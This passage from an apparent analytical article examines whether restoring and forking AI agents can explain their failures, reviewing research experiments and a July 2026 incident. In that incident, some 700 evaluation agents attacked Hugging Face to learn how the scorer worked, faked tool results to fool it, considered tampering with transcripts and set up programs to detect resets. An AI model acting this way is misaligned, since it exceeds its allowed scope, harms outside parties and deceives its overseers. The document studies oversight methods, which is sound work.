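Keeping both steps raises the failure rate by 0.91. Keeping one step adds 0.70 if the other is already in place and 0.21 if it is not. Doubling these figures gives 1.40 and 0.42, so neither can be used as each step's share of the 0.91. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each step's effect over the possible orders of adding the steps. Each step gets (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. From sampled runs, CAR estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and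 almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. Its total was 0.909.

Shah tested CAR only on artificial cases like this one and a three-step run in which the middle step was decisive. These tests show that the calculations recover a known answer, but not that CAR finds the cause when a real model works through a long context. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

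Shapley values can also hide a distinction that matters for repairs. Suppose the memory store holds two notes, the waiver and another that reads "approve all refunds for this customer". In one version of the case, either note is enough to make the agent pay, and in the other, the agent pays only if it sees both:

| Notes kept | Refund rate if either is enough | Refund rate if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
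| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the waiver | 1 | 0 |
| Only the approval | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each note | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values are the same in both cases, but deleting one note prevents the refund only when both are needed. When either is enough, an inspector who removes each note separately sees no change and may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Reporting the refund rate for all four combinations avoids this mistake. Ten notes would have 1,024 combinations, so the inspector should start by removing all ten notes. If the agent still issues the refund, it did not need any of them. If it stops, the inspector can restore each note separately to see which are enough on their own.

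### Inputs the agent would never meet

An inspector may change an input to something that could never occur in the shop. If the inspector replaces the note with random letters, the fork shows how the agent handles a corrupted memory store. If the inspector deletes the note's text from a saved context but leaves the lookup in place, the model sees an empty reply where the harness would normally report that it found no notes. In either case, the agent may refuse because something looks broken. The filler in the 60 forks should also be something staff could plausibly write, since a strange note could change the agent's behaviour even if its content is irrelevant.

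Forced actions have this problem too. If the inspector makes the agent approve a $50,000 refund, its later steps follow from a decision the model would almost never make. Surio and colleagues avoid this by drawing the alternative action from the agent's own model, as CAR does when it resamples. Strange inputs are appropriate when the question is about them, as when a security tester wants to know what the agent does with a note an attacker planted.

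For the refund, the inspector can take the filler from another customer's real notes. To create the forks without a note, the inspector can delete the note from the memory store before 10:00:00 and let the harness run the lookup as usual. The model then gets the reply it gets for any other customer without notes.

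## Results of experiments that fork agents

*ReplayRCA* does on a larger scale what the shop's inspector would do with one refund. Its agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer, where they read policies, look up orders, pay refunds, adjust stock and send emails. OpsWorld is deterministic and keeps all its records in one data structure. A program checks the finished work against the correct outcome, and refunds must match to the cent.

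### Repairing failed runs in a simulated shop

The researchers ran small models as agents on tasks with deliberate traps, such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts, which left 78 failures. They also collected 65 successful runs. They then restored each run to just before its first irreversible action, had the agent repeat that action, and let it continue five times. In at least two of the five continuations, 16 of the 78 failures turned into successes and 24 of the 65 successes turned into failures. The researchers dropped these unstable runs, which left 62 failures.

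The researchers showed each of 13 models a complete failed run, averaging 66 steps, told it that the run had failed, and asked it to name one step and a replacement action. They stripped explanations from the replacement action so the model could not pass the agent a plan. To test each answer, they restored the run to the chosen step with the usual byte-for-byte check, carried out the replacement and let the same agent finish the task five times. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate of five control forks from the same step.

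In one run, the agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different repairs:

| Replacement | Successes | Control successes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
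| Refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The third replacement looks harmful because the agent often recovered from that point in the control forks, where it repeated its own action. Without those controls, the replacement would look merely useless.

Grok 4.7, from xAI, had the highest average gain, 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3. No difference between any two of the 13 models was significant after correction for the 78 pairwise comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Raising it for Haiku added 15.2 points, which would have moved it from last place to fourth. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because they needed more than one correction.

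When the researchers forked from a random step and had the agent repeat its own action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They describe this as the amount of luck that the control forks remove from every score, but at the steps the models chose, the controls removed only about 2 to 12 points. The agent's chance of recovering by itself apparently depends a lot on where the fork starts, so an inspector who forks from several steps needs separate control forks for each.

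ReplayRCA also tested the shortcut of always choosing the last step. Naagarajan and Streif had found that this choice matches the labels in existing collections of failures 67% to 96% of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to change the last step, its gain fell from 45.2 points to 28.1. Changing the last step works well when the agent merely left something out at the end, but it cannot undo an earlier mistake, such as a wrong refund made 20 steps before.

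A repair can succeed without identifying the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount can fix the outcome. Both repairs are scored as correct, which suits an owner who wants to prevent the next bad refund, but an auditor who wants to know why the agent paid the wrong amount has to change the suspected cause itself.

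### Explaining a failure and preventing one

The same researchers tested whether a model that can explain a failure afterwards can also prevent it. Five models supervised the 62 failures and 25 stable successes without knowing which was which. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, with at most one replacement per run. The researchers call this live oversight, although the supervisor watches a recording and the agent runs again only after the supervisor replaces an action.

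Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the failures afterwards, so the researchers could compare the two abilities on the same runs:

| Model | Gain when diagnosing afterwards | Gain when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only Sol's gap, 14.5 points before rounding, was statistically significant. Sol usually stepped in early, and 81% of its interventions on the failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could still make its mistake afterward. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with published weights, did about as well as the best supervisor. One model out of four is weak evidence for a general rule, but a shop that wants to stop bad refunds should test how well its supervisor stops them and not rely on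 how well it explains old ones.

### Repairs that happen by chance

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often trying again fixes a failure. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three frameworks for teams of agents, which produced 536 failures. Restarting the failed tasks from the beginning without guidance, up to three times each, solved 6.90% of them. Two methods that give the agents feedback on their failed answer solved 4.29% and 3.73%. A researcher who tested only the feedback methods would have credited them with repairs that restarting produces at least as often.

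Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once, even at temperature zero. One accepted repair was a guess that happened to be right. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents could not get the data. On a rerun, they answered 30% based on general historical patterns.

To control for chance, Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which records every model answer and tool reply. To fork a run, it restarts the framework and feeds it the recorded answers up to the chosen step, stopping if any request differs from the recording. From that step on, the models and tools respond live. The original failure recurred in 80.78% of these forks, compared with 67.97% of full reruns. The difference was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse two or three steps and about 26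 when it could reuse nine or more.

SymTrace rebuilds the agents' side of the run but does not restore outside services. In one task, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the fork's request with a "too many requests" error.

Luan and colleagues also had SymTrace look for suspicious steps, fork there and add an instruction suited to the apparent error. A single such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for a single intervention made at a random step without that evidence. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment does not separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of the instruction.

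The lack of a control makes *CausalFlow* harder to interpret. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, had a model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. They called a step causally responsible if at least one correction turned the failure into a success. By this method they repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%, on four sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Repaired failures | How the researchers decided that the repair worked |
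|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 173 of 330 | A model predicted the outcome |
| Short Python programs | 201 of 488 | They ran the code against its tests |
| Difficult web questions | 32 of 146 | A model graded the answer |
| Medical web questions | 149 of 335 | A model graded the answer |

Only the 201 Python repairs are based on code that the researchers ran. The repair rate is still uncertain because the reported 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems listed. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand in each of the two sets of web questions and judged 90.9% and 86.2% of the clear cases correct. They excluded eight of the 30 difficult web questions as too unclear.

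The researchers also showed the right answer to the model that proposed corrections, but told it not to use the answer directly. When they removed the answer in a smaller test, the share of proposals that worked fell by 21 percentage points on the difficult web questions and 6 on the medical ones, but rose by 6 on the Python programs. An inspector investigating a real refund may not have the right answer to give the model.

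Bonagiri and colleagues ran no control forks, so they did not measure how often a failed run looks successful by chance when it is rerun or regraded. If that rate were 10%, then with three tries per step, 27% of irrelevant steps would count as responsible, and a ten-step run would have a 96% chance of wrongly identifying at least one step. The real rate may be much lower, especially for the Python tests.

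### Changing what the agent remembers or inherits

Other experiments change the agent's history or the files it works with instead of its actions. In long conversations, harnesses often replace older messages with a summary, as Codex does. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared forks of an agent working in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps, at 590 points where a harness had summarised its context. In one group of forks the agent kept its recent messages in full, and in the other it got the new summary and only the latest exchange. The researchers ran 4,640 forks of up to five actions each.

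At the first action, the forks with the new summary made more calls that an app rejected, about 10.8 more per 100 forks. They also repeated earlier calls more often, especially from the second action on. AppWorld keeps its data, so the agent could usually look up anything the summary had left out, but this took extra work.

In a separate test, Min and colleagues asked the model for its next action at the end of a task without carrying the action out. When they limited the context to about 2,000 tokens, the model stopped in 44.6% of samples when given a summary and 77.2% when given only the newest messages, compared with 66.6% when given its full history. An agent that does not recognise that it has finished may repeat an action. If the shop's agent had summarised its conversation before 10:00:03, the control fork should therefore contain that summary. A control with the full conversation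 would test an agent that had more information than the original.

The effect also varies widely between summaries. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most summaries add a little work, while a few do severe damage. An inspector who suspects a particular summary needs to fork at that summary, because the average effect is a poor guide to its effect.

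The hashes that Min and colleagues compared do not show that AppWorld returned to the same state before each fork. But both groups of forks went through the same re-execution, so the comparison between them is more credible than a claim about the original run.

An agent also inherits the results of its earlier work. *ChainSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on chains of real bugs in the same codebase, where later fixes depend on earlier ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was reset to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. *ChainSWE* attributes 48% of the later failures to inherited code. Agents did only marginally better when they kept the history of their previous fixes, so poor fixes left in the code seem to do more damage than losing that history.

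The 22-point gap may overstate the agents' mistakes. *ChainSWE* acknowledges that some tests require details missing from the bug descriptions. Code reset to the correct state probably already contains those details, but an agent that fixed the earlier bug sensibly could not have guessed them.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed the label on a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, while keeping the files and wording the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite this experiment for the effect of a claim's source. Models corrected the claim more often when it was labelled as coming from another source, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type. Labelling the claim as a memory worked best in most of the maths experiments, and labelling it as a user's message worked best in logical deduction.

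The experiment had no files, services or earlier run to restore. It measured whether the model pointed out an error in a problem, which is very different from refusing a refund. But it gives inspectors a reason to preserve labels as carefully as text. If a harness rewrites the waiver note into a summary that the model reads as its own earlier thinking, the model may question the waiver less than it would have in the original note.

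### Two runs that separate after one step

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, encountered a limit on comparing changed runs when they studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. The harness gave the model a list of possible actions at each page, but in 32.6% of 2,071 cases the model chose an action not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

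To study the model's internal computations, the researchers wanted pairs of runs that differed in only one respect. They took steps at which the model had chosen a valid action and removed that action from the list. The model then invented an action in only 38% of cases. After a single step, the changed run had diverged too much from the original for the researchers to compare the two, because clicking a different link leads to a different page, with a different list of actions and a different history.

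Even with a perfect snapshot, the two runs could separate as soon as the agent acted differently, which is what the change was supposed to make possible. An inspector can compare two forks step by step only until they separate. After that, it is more useful to compare how often each group of forks ends in a refund.

Control forks also diverge from one another. If two identical forks chose different actions at 5% of steps, only about 3% of such pairs would still be on the same path after 66 steps, the average length of a failed run in *ReplayRCA*. In a long run, a changed fork taking a different path is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of the change.

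Experiments differ in how long they run each fork. Min and colleagues stopped after five actions, which captures the immediate effects of the change but misses slower ones. *ReplayRCA* lets the agent finish, so it captures the outcome that matters to an owner, but chance events along the way also affect that outcome. An inspector who lets forks finish will generally need more of them to see an effect of the same size.

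Aghzal and colleagues also found that removing information has no effect when the model can get it elsewhere. When they corrupted the list of actions at steps where the model had chosen correctly, the choice changed only if the list was the model's sole source. At about half of these steps, the agent had used the same value before and recovered it from its history. Deleting the waiver note late in a conversation could have no effect for the same reason, if the agent has already repeated the waiver to the customer.

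### What the experiments restored

| Experiment | What the researchers restored or rebuilt | What ran again | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReplayRCA* | The shop's records and the agent's history, with every tool reply checked | The agent until it finished | Simulated shop |
| Luan and colleagues | The agents' side of the run, from recorded answers | Models and tools from the chosen step on | Web tasks, some with live services |
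| Bonagiri and colleagues | The steps before the correction | Code tests for Python; elsewhere a model judged the result | Containers, maths problems and cached web searches |
| Min and colleagues | The apps' data, by re-executing commands | The agent for up to five actions | Simulated apps |
| *ChainSWE* | The code, in a correct state or as the agent left it | The agent's work on the next bug | Containers |
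| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | The model's answer to one claim | None |
| Aghzal and colleagues | Nothing outside the model's input | The agent's next steps | Live websites |

The strongest results about whole runs come from environments that the researchers could rebuild. In the two experiments that involved live websites, the researchers could not return the sites to an earlier state. None of the seven experiments forked a deployed agent while its memory store and services were in use, so no staff edited orders and no other sessions wrote notes during the experiments.

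Forking from a restored state is rare even in research. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. The counts fall to zero and two if re-executing commands, as Min and colleagues did, does not count as restoring. These counts are rough because the models disagreed about other categories and the papers came from one reading list.

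*ReplayRCA* (October 2026) also forks agents, and it runs a control fork for every repair. Its method needs an environment that the researchers can restore and a program that can check the result. They expect it to work with containers, databases and virtual machines but have not yet tried it on them.

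## Whether copying makes agents easier to inspect than people

If a member of staff had paid the 400 dollars, the shop could have asked why, but it could not have sent that person back to 9:59:59, hidden the waiver note and watched again. The shop can sometimes do this with an agent. Some researchers see this as a reason to expect AI systems to be easier to oversee than people.

The 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argues more broadly that people have much more powerful methods for controlling AIs than for controlling each other, and that better methods are also easier to research. Most of its case is about training, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers directly. But Belrose also holds that an overseer who could only write prompts would still be better off with an AI than with a human, because the overseer could run many controlled experiments,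 which copying makes possible.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, asked whether the argument would survive if developers trained future AI very differently from today's language models. Belrose replied that it would in most cases, as long as developers could still adjust the model directly. That dispute matters less for current agents, which do run on language models. For them, the argument from copying needs four premises:

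1. An inspector can copy the state that shapes the agent's behaviour.
2. What a copy does is evidence of what the original would do.
3. Changing one thing in a copy reveals what caused the behaviour.
4. A snapshot exists when somebody needs it.

An incident in July 2026 puts all four to the test.

### What the Hugging Face investigators had

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specific software vulnerability. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another on an internal server for software packages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the tests were scored.

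These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Part of the agents' state | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
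|---|---|---|
| Contexts | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts, and the end of some |
| Messages | A copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board, made on 20 July | Messages that agents left elsewhere |
| Times | The approximate start and end of each transcript | The time of each action |
| Sandboxes | Descriptions in the transcripts | Files and running processes that they could restore |
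| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents | The research model, which ran about 95% |

The investigators had extensive logs but no agent they could restart. The logs were also incomplete at first. OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these contained only about 30% of the attack-related messages. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more.

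The time of each action had to be estimated from moments when an agent had looked up the time. When a known time was hidden and estimated from the known times around it, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by nine hours. The errors are probably larger in stretches of a transcript where the agent rarely checked the time.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Forking would have reduced this problem because a program can count how many copies join an attack without interpreting their reasoning.

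Nobody could run the research model because, according to OpenAI's report, the company had locked away its weights by 23 July and stopped all use of it on 25 July. The weights still exist, so OpenAI could in principle make the model available for forking, but the running agents are gone. According to The Decoder, METR now argues that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and get complete transcripts or environments.

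### Thinking kept in notes and tools

Much of what shaped these agents was text. The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget, so it wrote up its findings for a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer later assigned work to hundreds of others. An inspector with a copy of the newcomer could replace those findings with an empty file and see whether it still took charge. Nobody can erase from an employee's memory what a colleague told them. Text is also much easier to edit than a model's weights, where a single fact may depend on many numbers.

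But the text was spread over several services. The message board was on OpenAI's own server, but the agents also kept files in somebody else's account at a storage company and ran programs in a sandbox that belonged to another company's customer. OpenAI could copy its own server without asking anyone. It needed other companies' cooperation to copy the rest, and some of the files could have changed or disappeared in the meantime.

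Text is not always readable either. The agents wrote in dense abbreviations and split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified on the board, and found that individual messages made little sense without the surrounding transcript. Even so, they could trace almost any message to its author, which would be hopeless for spoken conversations among 1,200 people.

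Deleting an agent's notes does not remove what it learned in training. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents were already exchanging notes on the package server. A copy with an empty message board would still run on the same weights and might start a new board. Running such a copy can help an inspector learn what the notes contributed, but the result would not show that the notes did not matter.

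OpenAI's containers also sometimes reset themselves, causing a partial rollback in which the agent returned to an earlier state but its messages stayed on the message board. One agent reasoned about messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending. An inspector would cause the same confusion by restoring a single agent and connecting it to the current board.

### A consistent cut across 1,200 agents

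If all 1,200 agents could write directly to one another, a snapshot would have to cover 1,438,800 one-way channels. Because they communicated mainly through one board, it would have to cover only 2,400, one to the board and one from it for each agent.

During the period the investigators studied, the board received about 1.1 million entries in five days, an average of two to three a second. Most were pieces of files. If OpenAI had saved the agents one after another over 30 seconds without stopping them, an agent saved late could have read a question that an agent saved early had not yet asked when it was saved.

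Chandy and Lamport's markers would prevent this, but the package server and every agent's harness would need to support them. It would be simpler to stop the board from answering, save each agent when it next pauses between tool calls, save the board, and then let everything continue. While the board is stopped, agents can't affect each other through it, so it would not matter if saving took ten minutes. If an agent was partway through posting a message, OpenAI would also have to save the unfinished request and deliver it after a restore.

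Several facts about the incident would have made even this difficult:

- The agents had other channels, including other parts of the same server, an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages sent through the server, but a single message by another route can break the cut.
- Background programs could post too. One message appeared about three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent behind it ended. OpenAI would have had to save the sandboxes of agents that seemed to have finished.
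- The agents might have noticed. Some had set up programs that posted to the board at regular intervals, so that a gap would reveal a reset. Stopping the board would have caused a gap in all of them at once.
- Hugging Face's systems were outside OpenAI's reach, like the payment service in the shop.

OpenAI would also have needed to know that the server was part of the agents' memory. Its engineers had set up the server to deliver software packages, so a sensible snapshot boundary drawn in June would probably have left it out.

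An investigator can still build a consistent cut of the transcripts afterwards. If an agent's transcript contains a message from the board, the sender must have posted it earlier, even if the estimated times conflict with that order. Wijk and colleagues matched many messages with the agents that wrote and read them. With a complete set of matches, an investigator could choose a stopping point in each transcript so that every message an agent has read has already been sent. The matches do not depend on clocks, whereas the estimated times, with a typical error of 12 seconds, are too imprecise to establish this order on such a busy board.

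The result would be a set of contexts without sandboxes, which is enough to ask a model for its next decision but not to let it carry on working. Rerunning the recorded commands would sometimes fail to rebuild the sandboxes, because at least 96 transcripts contain tool results that the agents faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. In one of them, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The context accurately records what the model saw, but the command never ran, so running it now would produce a sandbox that the agent never had.

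### Copies that recognise a test

A copy that passes the checks described earlier should act much as the original would have. Unlike a person, it does not remember previous experiments, so an inspector can ask 50 copies the same question without any of them getting used to it.

A copy may still behave differently if it suspects a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that training had reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. They also found that the model often mentioned being tested in its reasoning, and that this awareness made covert acts less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

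Byrnes points out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it. He was discussing whether training would remove a hidden aim, but his example also applies to inspecting forks. An agent might misbehave only in rare circumstances, so 50 well-behaved copies forked at an ordinary moment are weak evidence that it never would.

An agent forked from a real session should be less likely to suspect a test, because the customer, the complaint and the earlier tool results are genuine. OpenAI researchers described a related test in late 2025. They took past conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the model's last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. Little in these conversations looks staged, but testing a replacement model does not explain the original model's answer.

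A fork of an agent that uses tools is harder to disguise. When it contacts a simulated payment service, it may notice an odd error message or a reference number in the wrong format. The agents in the July incident read the paper about ExploitGym to work out how its scorer operated and compared notes about when containers reset, so agents like them might well spot a poor simulator. The inspector can avoid this problem by measuring only the agent's first decision, before any simulated service has replied, but this leaves out everything the agent would have done later.

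Those agents also show that recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour. They knew they were in an evaluation and often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all continued. Their belief that a scorer was watching did affect how they treated their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with them, and the reasons they gave were always about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. It would be useful to fork such an agent, correct this belief, and check whether the tampering stopped.

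An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness. After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and standing instructions from its Codex product instead of the lighter instructions used in research could reduce this behaviour to less than 1% of its previous rate. The original agents ran with the lighter setup, so an inspector who restored one of their contexts inside Codex might see no attack and wrongly conclude that the July behaviour was a fluke.

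### Causes outside the copied session

Someone inspecting a person has to infer causes from what that person did once, or from experiments on other people. The investigations of the July incident show why forks would help, since much of their evidence was correlational.

For example, 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that unsolved tasks drove agents to the board. However, agents also took part more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and an agent with an unsolved task probably uses more of its allowance. Researchers could fork an agent, hold the allowance fixed, and give one group of forks a solvable task. Another group could keep the unsolved task but find no messages on the server.

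Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. Of these attackers, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An attacker could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully. Even an accurate sorting would show only what the attackers wrote before joining. If copies of them still joined after learning exactly how the scorer worked, the most common reason would not be the decisive one.

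Forks could also test a safeguard. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer over recorded sessions from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A fork could show what a very persistent agent would have done after the reviewer blocked its first attempt, which this test does not.

Some causes of an agent's behavior come before the session. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that out-of-bounds probing of the environment had increased during one of the runs that produced the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. All forks of a July session share that training, so comparing them cannot show what it contributed. Developers can instead remove part of the training data and observe how the resulting model behaves, an experiment METR also recommends, according to The Decoder. Only the developer has the data and computing power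 for this, so a shop that rents a model cannot do it.

Causes can also lie in the other agents. A fork of one agent could read the old messages on the board, but if it asked a new question, it would need another agent to answer. The inspector could fork all 1,200 agents together and let them talk, but this would mean running the whole group for days. It would also give only one observation of how the group behaves, because the agents influence one another. To learn whether a change makes such an attack less likely, the inspector would need to run many groups of 1,200.

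### Whether anyone saved a snapshot

An employee can usually answer questions after an incident, but an agent's session may leave nothing to question unless its owner saved it at the time.

The main attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. If it had kept each automatic snapshot for seven days, the oldest one available on 20 July would have been from 13 July, the last day of the attack. Snapshots made only after an alarm would have helped only if somebody had taken an earlier alarm seriously. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

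Stopping an incident can also destroy the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down programs that agents had created, wiped compromised machines and started rebuilding a cluster. These steps made sense for security, but each removed state that a fork would need. When OpenAI had an earlier problem with the package server, on 5 July, it took the server offline and preserved its storage before starting again with an empty one. Owners could do the same for agents by freezing and copying each sandbox before wiping it. They would have to keep the copies isolated, because they would contain the same malicious programs and stolen credentials.

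Storing snapshots costs less than one might expect. Suppose an agent's processes use 1 gigabyte of memory and change 12% of it at each step, about the average DeltaBox reports for coding agents. A thousand steps would take up 120 gigabytes, and 1,200 such agents would need 144 terabytes. At a typical cloud storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that comes to about $2,900 a month, far less than the investigators' $400,000 in API credits. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and could not have known in advance which ones would matter. Saving 30,000 would cost about $72,000 a month. An owner could save every context and message, which take little space, and keep full sandboxes for only a few days or only for the riskiest tasks.

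Privacy law, however, can limit how long the shop keeps snapshots. A snapshot of its agent contains the customer's complaint, the notes about them and perhaps their address. European data protection law requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and often to delete it when the person asks. If the shop deletes the notes from the live memory store but keeps the snapshots, restoring one brings the notes back. Deleting them from the snapshots too would change an input whose effect an inspector may want to test.

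The law makes an exception for data an organization needs for a legal claim, which might cover a disputed refund but not every conversation the agent has had. The shop could encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to delete the data. Forks involving other customers would still work, as long as the agent's running memory did not mix customers' data.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but this rule doesn't require them to save a state from which the agent can run again. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. According to The Next Web, Europe's reporting rules may also not cover the research model that did most of the work in the July incident. For now, whether an inspector can fork an agent after an incident depends mostly on what its owner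 chose to save.
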